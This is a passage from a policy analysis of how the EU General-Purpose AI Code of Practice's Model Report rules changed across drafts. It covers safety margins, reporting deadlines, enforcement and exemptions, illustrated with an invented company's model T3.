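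Confidence is the least developed part. Under Measure 3.4 of the final text, the company estimates the probability and severity of harm, and may express the estimate as a label such as "moderate". The margins show how much error the company has allowed for, but no provision requires the company to say how likely it thinks its whole argument is to be correct.

### One model under four texts

Suppose an invented company, Tarnwell, wants to release a model called T3. Under Tarnwell's Framework, a model reaches the cyber-offence tier if it breaks into at least 20 of 40 simulated company networks in a test without human help. Tarnwell considers the risk of a model at that tier unacceptable without strong safeguards.

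| Test of T3 | Networks broken into | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguards, testers do all they can to bring out its ability | 17 of 40 | 42.5% |
| Safeguards on, ordinary requests | 3 of 40 | 7.5% |
| Safeguards on, expert testers spend a week trying to get round them | 9 of 40 | 22.5% |

Tarnwell's previous model gained 6 percentage points in the six months after release, as users built better tools around it. Outside testers once got 4 points more out of a model than Tarnwell's own staff had.

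Under the **first draft**, Tarnwell reports the three scores, describes the tests and states the uncertainty of the results. With only 40 networks, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the score without safeguards runs from about 29 to 58 per cent, so T3's true ability could be above or below the tier. Tarnwell does not have to explain what this implies, so the AI Office has to compare 42.5 with 50 itself.

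The cost-benefit clause would have mattered if the tests had gone worse. If the expert testers had got past the safeguards and T3 had broken into 22 networks, Tarnwell's Framework would have required the company to stop. The company could then have argued that T3 would save defenders €250 million a year, while a 2 per cent annual chance of a €5 billion attack is an expected loss of €100 million a year. If it had used that analysis to justify release, the report would have had to include it in enough detail for others to examine the figures.

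Under the **second draft**, Tarnwell has to state a claim and argue for it. The simplest claim is that T3 is not capable enough to reach the tier, but this also requires a considerable safety margin. Tarnwell allows 6 points for later improvement and 4 for ability its testers may have missed, and treats any model that scores 40 per cent or more as having reached the tier. T3 scored 42.5 per cent, so the claim fails.

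Tarnwell therefore has to rely on its safeguards. It now claims that even skilled attackers could not get T3 to perform at the level of the tier. As evidence, it cites the 22.5 per cent that expert testers achieved. Adding the 10-point margin gives 32.5 per cent, still well under 50. The report then has to state when this conclusion would fail, for example if someone published a reliable way around the safeguards. Under the draft's provisional targets, Tarnwell should also report uncertainty for all the evaluations it relies on, and other people should have reproduced half of those it uses for the highest tier. The report could include a cost-benefit analysis, but that could not justify T3 if the risk remained unacceptable.

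Under the third draft, Tarnwell would have to describe how the harm would happen and estimate the risk in a form comparable with its criteria. It might describe a small criminal group that uses T3 to shut down hospital networks, and put the chance of an attack causing €500 million in losses at 3 per cent a year. It would use the test score as an indicator of how close T3 is to the tier. Measure II.4.4 allowed a company to stop after simple tests if they conclusively ruled out a level of risk, but a score of 42.5 per cent can't rule out that T3 could reach the limit of 50, so Tarnwell would need more thorough evaluations. In its report, it would then have to justify the decision to release T3.

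Under the **final text**, Tarnwell must justify its conclusion that T3's cyber-offence risk is acceptable, and do the same for the other three compulsory risks, any others it has identified, and the total risk. Because the argument now relies on the safeguards, Appendix 3.3 requires Tarnwell to test them in proportion to that reliance, including against attackers who retrain the model to remove them. Tarnwell must explain its 10-point margin and show that it has allowed for safeguards failing. It must also list the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold, such as someone publishing a way around the safeguards or T3 being given new hacking tools, and update the report if one of them occurs.

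The AI Office could check part of this argument with simple arithmetic. A 95 per cent confidence interval for the expert testers' score runs from about 12 to 38 per cent. Even if the true figure is 38, adding the 10 points of margin gives 48, which is just below the tier, so this part of the argument holds, but only narrowly. If Tarnwell had used 400 networks, the interval would have been much narrower and the margin easier to defend.

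The weakest step is the assumption that a week of expert testing represents what criminals around the world could do over several months. Under Appendix 3.2, Tarnwell's testers must at least match the attackers in its own scenario, so Tarnwell has to choose that scenario carefully. But no provision requires it to raise this objection in the Model Report and answer it, so a reviewer would have to ask for its response.

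## When the report is due, and how it relates to the company's decision

In the first draft, the Chairs required a company to send the AI Office the same document that its own decision-makers used, before they decided whether to release the model. The Chairs removed both requirements in the second draft, so the AI Office now receives the company's reasoning later, in a version that the company may have written for the AI Office alone. But the Chairs have since tightened the rule on the decision itself, and under the final text a company may release a model only if it has found the risks acceptable.

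### One document for the company and the AI Office

Measure 13 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* would have required the company to write the report at "appropriate decision points" in a model's development and deployment, and to base its decisions on it. For a large model, this could have meant several reports, for example one before the company extended training and another before release.

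Sub-Measure 13.8, headed "Equivalency", also required any report the company shared with the AI Office to be the same as the one it used internally for the decision. Together, the two provisions would have let the AI Office see the report managers had when they made the decision. For example, the AI Office would have known if managers released a model after safety staff wrote in the report that their tests had been too short.

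The Chairs removed the rule after respondents objected that it was burdensome and would harm internal decisions. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives the example that legal departments might require strict approval before staff could research systemic risks.

A rule meant to tell the AI Office more about a model's dangers could leave the company knowing less about them. Once a paper that informs a release decision is also a regulatory filing, lawyers will want to check it before anyone circulates it. They will also have a reason to check the research behind it, or to discourage it. An engineer who wanted to find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen might have to ask permission first, because a bad result would go straight to the regulator.

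It is hard to judge how likely this was. The Chairs named no respondent and cited no company where it had happened, so the objection is a prediction about incentives. It is weaker for evaluation results, because Article 53 and Annex XI of the AI Act already entitle the AI Office to a detailed account of a provider's results on request. An embarrassing result could therefore reach the regulator even without Sub-Measure 13.8. The objection is stronger for the discussion around the results, where staff speculate, disagree and write bluntly. Annex XI doesn't cover that discussion, and people write differently when they expect a regulator to read what they write.

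The Chairs replaced the rule with Measure 5.3. They also proposed, as a provisional performance indicator, that a company's supervisory board should have access to at least everything the company documents for the AI Office. Instead of the AI Office seeing everything the company's leaders saw, the leaders would see everything the AI Office could ask for. The third draft dropped this indicator along with all the others.

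### Whether the two accounts can differ

Suppose the release committee at Tarnwell, the invented company, is discussing its model T3, and the head of security warns that one week of expert testing was too short. The committee approves the release anyway because its members believe criminals can already get similar help from a competitor's model. Staff then write a Model Report in which the only argument is that the expert testers' score plus the safety margin is well below the tier.

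Every figure in the report is correct, and the argument may be sound. But the report omits both the head of security's warning and the belief about the competitor's model that persuaded the committee, so the AI Office has no reason to check whether that model is as capable as the committee thought.

Under the second draft, Tarnwell would have had trouble defending this report, because Measure 5.3 called for the reasoning "used to justify" the decision. Even that wording is open to argument, since people can justify a choice with reasons other than the ones that led them to make it. In the final text, Samwald and colleagues separated the justification from the account of the decision. Measure 7.2 requires a justification for why the risks are acceptable, which need not be the one that moved the decision-makers, and a description of how the company made the decision. Tarnwell could write that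 its release committee reviewed the evaluation results and approved the release on a certain date. If the AI Office found out the main reason for the decision, it could object that the description leaves it out.

Which argument the report should give depends on what the AI Office wants to learn from it. If the Office only wants to know whether T3 is dangerous, it needs Tarnwell's best argument, even if someone thought of it after the decision. Scientists likewise often publish a cleaner argument than the one that first convinced them, and readers don't usually consider this a flaw. But the Office also needs the argument Tarnwell actually relied on if it wants to judge how well the company makes release decisions. It has good reason to want both, because under the Code Tarnwell sets its own risk tiers, and the same committee will decide about its next model.

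Sub-Measure 13.8 would not have settled the matter either, because it applied to the report and not to emails, slides or conversations. Tarnwell's committee could have received the polished report, complied fully with the equivalency rule, and still decided based on what its members believed about the competitor. Measure 13 required the decision to be based on the report, but an outsider can't easily tell whether it was. And if the lawyers had behaved as the respondents predicted, the AI Office and the committee would have received the same cautious document, with the head of security's warning removed.

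The final text offers some other ways to discover a gap. Under Measure 10.1, a company must keep track of the "key decisions" in its risk assessment and mitigation so that it can show them to the AI Office on request. This is the closest remaining provision to the equivalency rule, and the most useful of the checks, because it lets the AI Office compare the Model Report with records from the time. But the AI Office has to ask for the information, and the company may wait until then to compile it. Tarnwell would have to produce the committee's decision, but could argue that the security head's memo was not part of it.

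An employee might also tell the AI Office. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* had a separate commitment (II.13) not to retaliate against workers who give the AI Office information about systemic risks. The final text lists non-retaliation as one example of a healthy risk culture, though EU whistleblower law applies whatever the Code contains.

### From before the decision to the day of release

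Sub-Measure 20.3 of the first draft required companies to send reports to the AI Office "ahead of the decisions they pertain to", in particular before placing a new model on the market. The Chairs did not specify how far ahead, so a company that sent the report an hour before its board met would have complied with the wording. The rule also covered decisions about development, so the AI Office could have received reports on models that were still in training.

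Providers worried that sending the report in advance might suggest that they needed approval before deployment. The Chairs responded in Measure 19.4 of the second draft, which made the report due "by the time" the company places the model on the market. They encouraged but did not require companies to share it two weeks earlier. Providers raised the same concern about outside testing, warning of a "de facto pre-approval regime". The Chairs again pointed out that the Model Report, which would contain the testers' results, was due only at deployment.

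The first draft gave the AI Office no power to refuse a release, but the Office could still delay one by raising concerns. Suppose that Tarnwell sends its report on a Monday, plans to release T3 that Thursday, and on Wednesday receives a letter from the AI Office questioning the safeguards. Tarnwell may legally go ahead. But if T3 later helps someone shut down a hospital, the letter will be evidence against the company in court, and Tarnwell's lawyers would know that. Most companies would wait, which would give the AI Office something close to a power of approval that no law grants it.

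The same story can also support early submission. The AI Office has no income at stake in the release, and a question it asks on the Wednesday can prevent a harm that would be past preventing a month later. Providers fear an early look at the report for the same reason the public has an interest in one, because a report can change a decision only if someone reads it beforehand. The Chairs' compromise left the choice to the company. A firm that was confident of its argument could send the report early. Unfortunately, a firm with doubts could wait until the day of release, even though its report would be the more important one to read early.

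The Chairs kept one timing requirement in the second draft. Under Measure 6.3, a company had to document its evidence fully in a Model Report before deploying the model, even internally, but it did not have to share the report until the model reached the market.

The third draft's commitments on the Model Report (II.8) and on notifications (II.14) do not include a deadline. According to *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a set of industry comments in the German parliament's lobby register, companies would submit the report "upon placing" a model on the market. The comments don't object to this timing, but they do object to an earlier filing under Measure II.9.2, due four weeks after a company notified the Commission that a model met the systemic-risk threshold. That filing would have covered forecasts of the model's capabilities, its potential systemic risks,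 and the company's plans for assessing and mitigating them.

The commenters argued that most companies would have to file this before they finished training the model, and so before the evaluations that give a clearer picture of its risks. They called such a filing premature, incomplete and misleading, and wanted the Chairs to move the useful parts into the Framework and the Model Report. They were probably right that it would have been a poor guide to the finished model. But as a plan, it could have let the AI Office point out a missing test while the company still had time to run it, which no later document can do. The final text has no such filing, though the industry comments alone aren't enough to establish that the Chairs dropped it for this reason.

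The Chairs also dropped a separate duty to warn the AI Office. Sub-Measure 20.4 of the first draft required a company to notify the Office if it had strong reason to believe that a substantial systemic risk might materialise. Alongside it, the Chairs asked participants what would count as a strong reason. In the second draft, the general commitment on notifications still mentioned substantial systemic risks "where appropriate", but none of the measures under it explained when or how to report them. The third draft's commitment on notifications doesn't mention these risks, and the final text has no equivalent duty. A company that discovers a serious danger shortly before release must deal with it, but it doesn't have to alert the AI Office unless the danger has already led to a serious incident.

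### The final deadline

The final text requires a company to create the Model Report before placing the model on the market, and to give the AI Office access to the report no later than when it places the model (Measure 7.7). It no longer encourages companies to share the report two weeks earlier. Companies may redact the report only if national security law requires it.

The company may also delay submitting the report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers that the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must contain the justification for release, the conditions under which it would no longer hold, an account of how the company made the decision (all Measure 7.2), and any information about the model that materially changes the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). It doesn't have to contain the description of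 the model, the evaluation results, the details of the safeguards or the reports of outside evaluators.

The AI Office therefore gets the argument first and may not get the evidence until three weeks later. Until then, it can't properly assess a claim that "testers could not get past the safeguards", because it doesn't know who the testers were or what they tried. Still, this order is better than the reverse, because a company that has to commit to an argument on the day of release can't wait to see which of its results look best. Read literally, the rule delays only delivery, since the company must still have created the full report before release. In practice, a company with a finished report has little reason to ask for extra time, so the rule will mostly help companies that are still writing.

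If T3 were Tarnwell's first model under the Code and went on sale on Monday 1 March 2027, the latest dates would be as follows, assuming no public holidays.

| Latest date | What Tarnwell must do |
|---|---|
| 15 February | Confirm its Framework, which means completing its own internal approvals |
| 22 February | Give the AI Office access to the Framework |
| 1 March | Give the AI Office the Model Report, or an interim report |
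| 22 March | Deliver the full Model Report, if the AI Office accepts the delay |
| 1 September | Deliver an updated report, if T3 is still among its most capable models and has changed |

So the AI Office would have at least a week before the release to read Tarnwell's general policy, including the tiers and the mitigations planned for each. It may not have had any time by then to read the argument about T3.

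The second draft required a company to reassess each model at least every six months after deployment, and to check every six months whether its Framework was adequate. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, another industry submission in the German lobby register, argued that reporting on such assessments that often would divert safety engineers to writing redundant documents. It proposed that companies update their Model Reports only after major changes in a model's risk profile.

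The final text combines both approaches. A company must send an update when a justification stops holding, and at least every six months for its most capable models. The six-month rule doesn't apply if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools have stayed the same, or if the company will release a more capable model within a month. When the company deliberately changes a model already on the market in a way that calls for an update, such as giving it new tools, it must complete the assessment and the update before it releases the change. It then has five business days from confirming the update to give the AI Office access, so the AI Office may read the update after the change is released.

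### When a company must not proceed

All four texts cover when a company should hold back a model, but they differ in who writes the rule and how strictly it binds the company.

| Text | Rule on proceeding | Role of outsiders in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | The company writes conditions for not proceeding into its Framework (14.1), and conditions for resuming (14.2) | The company states when decisions will have outside input or require outside authorisation (14.3) |
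| Second draft | The company writes conditions for stopping if mitigations are insufficient (13.1), and must show acceptable risk before it resumes (13.2) | The company states "if and when" it will have outside input; the Code does not require any (13.4) |
| Third draft | The company uses its comparison of risks with its criteria "to inform" the decision (II.5) | Not in the commitments |
| Final text | The company "will only proceed" if it has determined that the risks are acceptable (4.2) | The company states whether outside input influences decisions and, if so, by what process (1.1) |

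In the first two drafts, a company's main duty was to write a stopping rule and follow it. The first draft left the content of that rule almost entirely to the company, but the company had to base its decision on the report and describe when it would take a model out of deployment or delete it. The second draft dropped deletion and instead called for a process for withdrawing a model and falling back on another one. The second draft also added staged release, in which a company might start with vetted users and widen access as it learned more.

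As worded, the third draft's commitment is the weakest of the four. It allows a manager to be informed by a finding that a risk is unacceptable and still release the model, though the detailed measures under Commitment II.5 may have been firmer.

Measure 4.2 of the final text puts the stopping rule in the Code itself, so a company can't satisfy it by writing lenient conditions and following them, unless its criteria for acceptable risk are also lenient. The rule also covers risks that the company can reasonably foresee will soon become unacceptable. Suppose Tarnwell expects a new hacking tool to push T3 past its limit in May. Before continuing, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add mitigations, and repeat the whole assessment.

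The measure also covers development and internal use, though less clearly than release. Taken literally, it means that a company that finds an unacceptable risk during training may not "proceed with the development". But the steps it lists concern market access, mitigations and another round of assessment, and building a mitigation often requires further training, for example to teach a model to refuse dangerous requests. The sensible reading is that the company may do the work needed to reduce the risk but may not otherwise continue development. The company decides how much training that work requires. There is also no Model Report to check this decision against, because Commitment 7 requires one only for models that go on the market. A company could use a powerful model internally for a year, bound by Measure 4.2 throughout, without having to send the AI Office a justification.

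The provisions on outside authorisation changed in the opposite direction. Sub-Measure 14.3 of the first draft required the company to state "when" its decisions would have outside input or require outside authorisation, such as from the AI Office. The word "when" implied that there would be such occasions. Together with the duty to send reports in advance, this could be read as outlining an approval procedure in which the AI Office reads the report and, for some tiers of risk, the company waits for an answer. Nothing obliged a company to include that wait in its Framework, but a company that wrote "never" would have looked evasive.

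The second draft changed "when" to "if and when" and stated that the measure did not require outside involvement or authorisation, only openness about whether there was any. The Chairs linked the measure to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, an earlier set of voluntary promises by AI companies. The final text drops the word "authorisation" and uses "whether". A company can now comply by stating that no government has a say in its releases. It must also record in the Model Report whether outside input informed the decision on that model.

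### Approval, licensing and enforcement

The providers' fear of formal approval had little support in the AI Act. Article 52 gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission after a general-purpose model meets the threshold for systemic risk, or after the provider learns that it will. The notice has to demonstrate that the model meets the threshold, not that it is safe, and the provider doesn't have to wait for a reply before release. The Act requires a conformity assessment for high-risk AI systems, such as some used in medicine or recruitment, but not for general-purpose models. Providers of high-risk systems must complete the assessment before putting them on the market, although in many cases they carry it out themselves.

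British offshore regulation is an example of an approval system. The operator of an oil platform must send its safety case to the regulator, normally at least six months before starting work, and may not operate the platform until the regulator has accepted it. If the regulator finds a gap in the argument, the platform stays shut until the operator fills it. Under the Code, a model with the same gap in its justification is already on sale, and the AI Office has to establish that something is wrong while people are using it. The public therefore bears much of the uncertainty that the company would bear under the offshore rules.

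Licensing also improves the argument, because an operator has good reason to answer objections in advance if the regulator can reject the document. But the offshore timetable would suit AI models badly. A six-month review is a small part of the life of a platform that may stand for thirty years, whereas a company may replace a model within a year and change it several times before then. A regulator that had to accept every significant change would either delay most of the industry or approve documents it had barely read.

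The case for an early look is strongest where a release can't be undone. If Tarnwell runs T3 on its own servers, it can switch the model off, but if it lets anyone download the weights, a recall won't reach the copies people have already made. The Chairs recognised this in the second draft, where the process for withdrawing a model applied only "where not openly released". Yet the final text sets the same deadline for both kinds of release. The AI Office may therefore receive the justification for an open model on the day of its release, when the power to order a recall stops being of much use.

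That power and the others date from 2 August 2026. artificialintelligenceact.eu lists requests for information, access to models and recalls among the Commission's enforcement actions from that date. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out these powers. The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can demand documents and information from a provider. It can evaluate the model if that isn't enough to judge whether the provider complies, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can then request that the provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

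Under Article 101, fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Tarnwell's turnover were €2 billion, the ceiling would be €60 million. A company can be fined for, among other things, failing to answer a formal request or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. This gives the AI Office a better tool against a selective account than anything in the Code. If the Office formally asked Tarnwell why the committee had approved T3, and Tarnwell's answer left out the competitor's model, the company could be fined.

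The Act itself doesn't require a Model Report or set a deadline for one, so a late or thin report wouldn't in itself breach the Act. A Signatory that missed the deadline would break its promise under the Code and would find it harder to rely on the Code as proof of compliance. To fine the company, the Commission would still have to show a breach of the Act, such as a failure to assess and mitigate systemic risks under Article 55. When setting a fine, the Commission must take into account commitments the company has made under a code of practice.

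In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the Act through a package known as the Digital Omnibus, mainly to delay and simplify the rules on high-risk AI systems. The Commission did not propose requiring permission before general-purpose models are released.

For the Code's first year, companies had to justify new models to an AI Office that couldn't yet fine them for a bad justification. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

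## How detailed the report must be, and which models are spared

The Code sets no minimum length for a Model Report, so a company could meet every deadline and still send the AI Office a few pages about a high-risk model or several hundred about a low-risk one. The Chairs tried to prevent this by making the required detail proportionate to the risk. They changed their minds more than once about how to measure proportionality and which models could be reported in less detail.

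### Detail in proportion to the risk

Sub-Measure 13.1 of the first draft tied the report's level of detail to the severity tier of the risk. Measure 5.1 of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* required the detail to match the highest tier that the model had reached, or that the company expected it to reach at any point in its development and use. The detail also had to be enough for the AI Office to assess the company's methods. The company had to explain in the report why the level of detail met both conditions.

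The wording about expectation matters for Tarnwell. Without safeguards, T3 scored 7.5 points below the cyber-offence tier, but adding Tarnwell's own 10-point margin would put it above the tier. Tarnwell should therefore write the fuller report now.

Companies set their own tiers, so a company that sets them high needs to write only a short report for most of its models. No version of the Code has fixed this weakness in the rule.

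The Chairs gave one example of an acceptable reason for less detail. A company could argue that its model was both well behind the state of the art and substantially similar to models already on the EU market. They presumably wanted both because a weak model can still be new in some dangerous way, for instance if it is the first that can run laboratory equipment.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* kept the two conditions in Measure II.8.1 but loosened them. The report now had to let the AI Office "understand" how the company had carried out its risk measures, which is easier than letting it assess the methods. In the new example, a company could justify less detail by arguing that its model was similar to others on the market, without also showing that it was behind the state of the art. On that reading, a company could shorten the report on one of the world's most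 capable models because a competitor had already released one like it. In a recital, however, the Chairs named high risk, uncertainty about what the model can do, and a provider's lack of expertise as reasons for a more thorough assessment.

The other measures under Commitment II.8 show that the third draft was closer to the final text than its short commitments suggest. Measure II.8.2 still required a "clear chain of reasoning", which had to show that the risk was acceptable, with a sufficient safety margin. None of these measures contains the term "safety case".

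In the final text, proportionate detail is only a principle in recital (c), and a company no longer has to justify the level of detail it chose. What Samwald and colleagues did instead was lengthen the list of things every report must contain. Under Measures 7.1 and 7.3, these include:

- the principles the model is meant to follow, and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a user types anything);
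- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, with an account of the tasks, the scoring and the way testers drew out the model's abilities;
- how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months.

This is probably the better design, because a sliding scale depends on the company's own opinion of its model, whereas anyone can see whether a report includes the system prompt.

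The final text also lets small and medium-sized enterprises, and the slightly larger firms that the EU calls small mid-caps, reduce the detail "to the extent necessary" to reflect their size and capacity. The third draft had instead listed the items that small firms could leave out, such as the validity and reproducibility of each evaluation. Article 56 of the AI Act supports some relief of this kind, and small firms can't write reports as detailed as those of large firms. But the relief applies at every level of risk, even though a developer's small size doesn't make its model less dangerous.

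### The numerical targets

The second draft also tried to express proportionality in numbers. The Chairs proposed key performance indicators for many of its measures, and several had a stricter target for the highest risk tier than for lower tiers.

| What the indicator measured | Highest tier | Lower tiers |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations in the report that are state of the art | 80% | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent drawing out the model's abilities, compared with the company's largest non-safety project | 75% | 33% |
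| Evaluations re-run every six months | 100% | 50% |
| Risks monitored after release | 75%, in at least three ways | 50%, in at least one way |

Other targets, such as comparing every identified risk with and without mitigations, did not depend on the tier. Three quarters of the evaluations in the report had to show high validity, meaning that the results were sound and also informative about the world outside the test. Larger companies had to spend a tenth of their research hours on exploratory safety work. The Chairs called all these targets preliminary and asked for comments.

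The third draft has no indicators. In their notes on six of the measures, the Chairs gave the same reason, that the indicators were vulnerable to "specification gaming", which means technically meeting a target in a way that defeats its purpose.

The 80 per cent target shows how easily this could happen. Suppose Tarnwell plans ten evaluations for the highest tier, and only six are state of the art. At 60 per cent, it misses the target. It could spend weeks improving two of the other four, or it could cancel three of them, which leaves six out of seven, or 86 per cent. Cancelling them would meet the target with less evidence than Tarnwell had planned to collect. The definition of "state of the art" would not have helped much, since it referred to what the majority of AI safety researchers would accept, and nobody polls them about each test.

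The Chairs dropped the target for engineering hours for a different reason. They thought it unsuitable for the size and structure of many providers, and not sufficient in any case. Industry had also criticized it. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft* argued that a fixed percentage of hours would lock in current methods and discourage companies from automating work such as red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. This is a good objection, because a company that adopts a tool that does ten hours of testing in one hour would look worse on the indicator while testing just as much.

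That paper and *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice* came from Microsoft. The German parliament's Lobbyregister, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2025), lists them under Microsoft Deutschland GmbH, which sent them to the German economy ministry on 10 February and 8 April 2025.

In the note on how companies allocate responsibility for risk, the Chairs wrote that stakeholders had also misread the indicators as compulsory.

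The third draft removed numbers such as "80 per cent" and instead required larger companies to explain, for each evaluation they used, why it counted as state of the art and how far others could reproduce it. Results reported to the AI Office also had to meet the standard of a paper accepted by a major machine learning conference or a leading journal. An explanation for every test is harder to game than a percentage but also harder to check, because the AI Office needs staff who can tell a good explanation from a bad one, whereas anyone can compare two percentages.

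The second draft called for half of the evaluations for the highest tier to have been reproduced. The final text defines rigorous evaluations as ones that are reproducible, and lists successful reproduction by independent third parties as only one way to show this. A company can therefore satisfy the Code with tests that nobody else has repeated.

The third draft also weakened the requirement to compare risk with and without mitigations, asking for the comparison only "as appropriate". Respondents had pointed out that a company can't always remove a mitigation to measure its effect, for example when safety training is built into the earliest stage of development. The final text again requires a comparison, now between the model with its safeguards and the "fully elicited" model, meaning the model after testers have done all they can to bring out its abilities.

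The final text sets one minimum that would be difficult to game. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include at least five random samples of test inputs and the model's outputs, and the AI Office can ask for more. These samples let a reader see what the test actually was. For example, if Tarnwell's "simulated company network" were just two computers with the password written in a text file, five samples would be enough to show it. They prove little statistically, because if a model fails one time in ten, five random samples will miss every failure about 59 per cent of the time.

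### Models that resemble older ones

Companies release many variants of the same model, including smaller ones, cheaper ones, and ones adjusted for a particular job. Testing each one from scratch would take time that safety staff could spend on something new. The Chairs accepted this argument from the second draft on, but how well an exemption for "similar" models works depends on how "similar" is defined.

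The second draft encouraged companies to use what they knew about similar models to reduce the depth of evaluation. To count as similar, models had to match so closely in architecture, training, capabilities, safeguards and several other respects that most AI safety researchers would expect them to have very similar risk profiles. A company in doubt could ask the AI Office. The definition did not require the older model to be safe, so a new model could qualify by closely matching a dangerous one.

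The third draft fixed this in Measure II.4.2, on "safely derived models". The older model had to have gone through the Code's risk process, met the company's acceptance criteria, reached the market and shown no serious safety flaw. The new model had to be derived directly from it, for instance by distillation (training a smaller model on a larger one's outputs), and its scores on general benchmarks could be at most negligibly higher. It qualified only if the company had made no changes likely to add dangerous abilities or weaken safeguards, and could foresee no new way for the model to cause harm.

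The Chairs worried that this measure could "open a big loop-hole" if it defined similar models too broadly, and they asked for critical feedback. In the same draft, though, they created a wider exemption from outside assessment before release. It covered any model "similarly safe as or safer than" another on the market, whether or not one descended from the other. The comparison model did not need to have gone through the Code's process if it was on the market before 2 May 2025.

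The final text has a single test, in Appendix 2, and it is closer to the wider version. The company first needs a "safe reference model". This must either have been on the market before the chapter's publication on 10 July 2025 or have completed the full risk process, with its Model Report already at the AI Office. The company must know enough about the reference model to make the comparison, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risk unacceptable. The new model then counts as similarly safe or safer if it meets three conditions:

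- the company foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about;
- the model scores no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin or minor gains that don't materially increase the risk;
- there are no known differences, such as weaker safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially.

The company applies the test to one risk at a time. Suppose Tarnwell distils T3 into a cheaper model, T3 Mini, and runs a quick benchmark for each of the four compulsory risks.

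| Risk | T3 | T3 Mini | Passes on scores? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 70 | 66 | Yes |
| Loss of control | 48 | 48 | Yes |
| Cyber offence | 61 | 55 | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation | 52 | 57 | Only if the gain doesn't materially increase the risk |

If the other conditions hold, Tarnwell doesn't have to give outside researchers free access to T3 Mini after release to study the first three risks. It does have to give them access to study manipulation, unless it can show that the five extra points make no material difference. The same test can excuse a company from outside evaluation before release, from publishing a summary of the report, and from the six-monthly updates. The exemption from updates requires the model to pass on every identified risk, so Tarnwell would lose it because of the manipulation score alone.

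T3 Mini still needs a justification that its risks are acceptable, and Tarnwell must explain in the Model Report how both models meet the criteria. Tarnwell can cover both in one report if the AI Office couldn't understand the risk process for one without the other. The final text drops the third draft's instruction to reuse the older model's analysis, although recital (c) says companies need not duplicate assessments that are still appropriate.

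Two features of the test are questionable. First, models released before 10 July 2025 can serve as references even if nobody has assessed them under the Code. This is tolerable as long as the scores have to stay level, because the frontier moves quickly and the clause will mostly help models that are well behind it. The second problem will last longer: a similarly safe model that completes the process can itself become the reference for the next one. If each version gains one point and Tarnwell calls each gain negligible, the fifth version is five points above T3, but no single comparison would reveal the full increase. Tarnwell would still have to find each version's risk acceptable, but without the outside evaluators who might have noticed the trend.

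A company also needn't apply the Code's security measures to a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free.

METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, drew on the final chapter to write a template Framework. The template's risk assessment process includes a heading for similarly safe or safer models. A company that follows the template would have to describe its approach to deciding whether a model qualifies before it had a particular model to exempt, which is a sensible precaution the Code doesn't require.

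### Updates and the six-month interval

The third draft dropped the second draft's six-month interval for reassessing deployed models, and the final text restored it. According to the Chairs, some stakeholders had read the interval as requiring a new Model Report every six months.

In its February paper, Microsoft called the six-monthly reports "not risk-based" and wanted updates only after major changes in risk. The Chairs reported a similar concern from many stakeholders, particularly providers, who expected more paperwork without a matching gain in safety.

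In the third draft, the Chairs largely agreed. They replaced the fixed cycle with a required update whenever a company had reason to believe that a material change had undermined its case for acceptable risk. They also removed the assessment of whether companies were following their Frameworks, but kept a yearly check on whether the Frameworks were adequate.

The Chairs were stricter about models still in training. If serious risks could arise during development, the company had to update the early filing that Microsoft's April paper opposed. These updates were due at set milestones, unless the company had completed one in the past twelve weeks. One of the Chairs' examples of such a risk was AI speeding up a company's own researchers fivefold.

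Other industry groups still thought the third draft too heavy. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve associations called the draft an encouraging step but found its reporting duties too cumbersome. In *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the Federation of German Industries (BDI) objected to "highly demanding and costly reporting and compliance burdens".

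Critics on the other side thought the Chairs had already conceded too much. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which took part in the drafting, complained that the third draft dramatically limited transparency. Its example was that providers had to disclose only their contact details, which concerns the documentation for all general-purpose models more than the Model Report. In *Feedback on the Third Draft of the GPAI CoP*, written for the Centre for European Policy, a German think tank, Küsters warned more broadly that under the influence of large American companies the Code might merely legitimise what those companies already did.

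The final text restored the six-month update for each company's most capable models, along with its exceptions for models that are unchanged, soon to be overtaken, or similarly safe. It also restored the yearly check on whether a company follows its Framework. It has no explanatory notes, so the Chairs' reasons are unknown.

The exception for unchanged models answers most of Microsoft's objection, because a company no longer has to rewrite a report when it has nothing new to say. The interval still provides a check on small changes, though the exception makes it look almost redundant, since a material change already requires an update at any time. If Tarnwell gives T3 a slightly better tool every month, it may honestly regard each change as immaterial and never update the report. After six months, however, it has to assess T3 as it now is.

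When the final text came out, Bitkom (2025), a German digital industry association, welcomed it as simpler than the early drafts but criticised its assessment duties as extensive and vaguely worded. The rules on updates and similar models support the criticism of vagueness, since they depend on terms such as "negligible margin", "minor increases" and "reasonable amount of time" without giving numbers for them. The AI Office could supply the numbers without amending the Code, because Signatories have agreed to interpret the chapter in line with its guidance.

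## Outside review and publication of the report

How much detail a report needs also depends on who will read it. Engineers write a safety case expecting someone else to challenge it, usually a regulator or an independent assessor. An outsider can challenge a Model Report by testing the model to check the company's results, or by reading the report to judge whether those results support the conclusion. The Chairs ended with fairly firm rules on outside testing but narrowed outside access to the report. The first draft would have made the whole report public, apart from redactions. The final text guarantees the full argument to only one outside reader, the AI Office.

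### Review in the first draft
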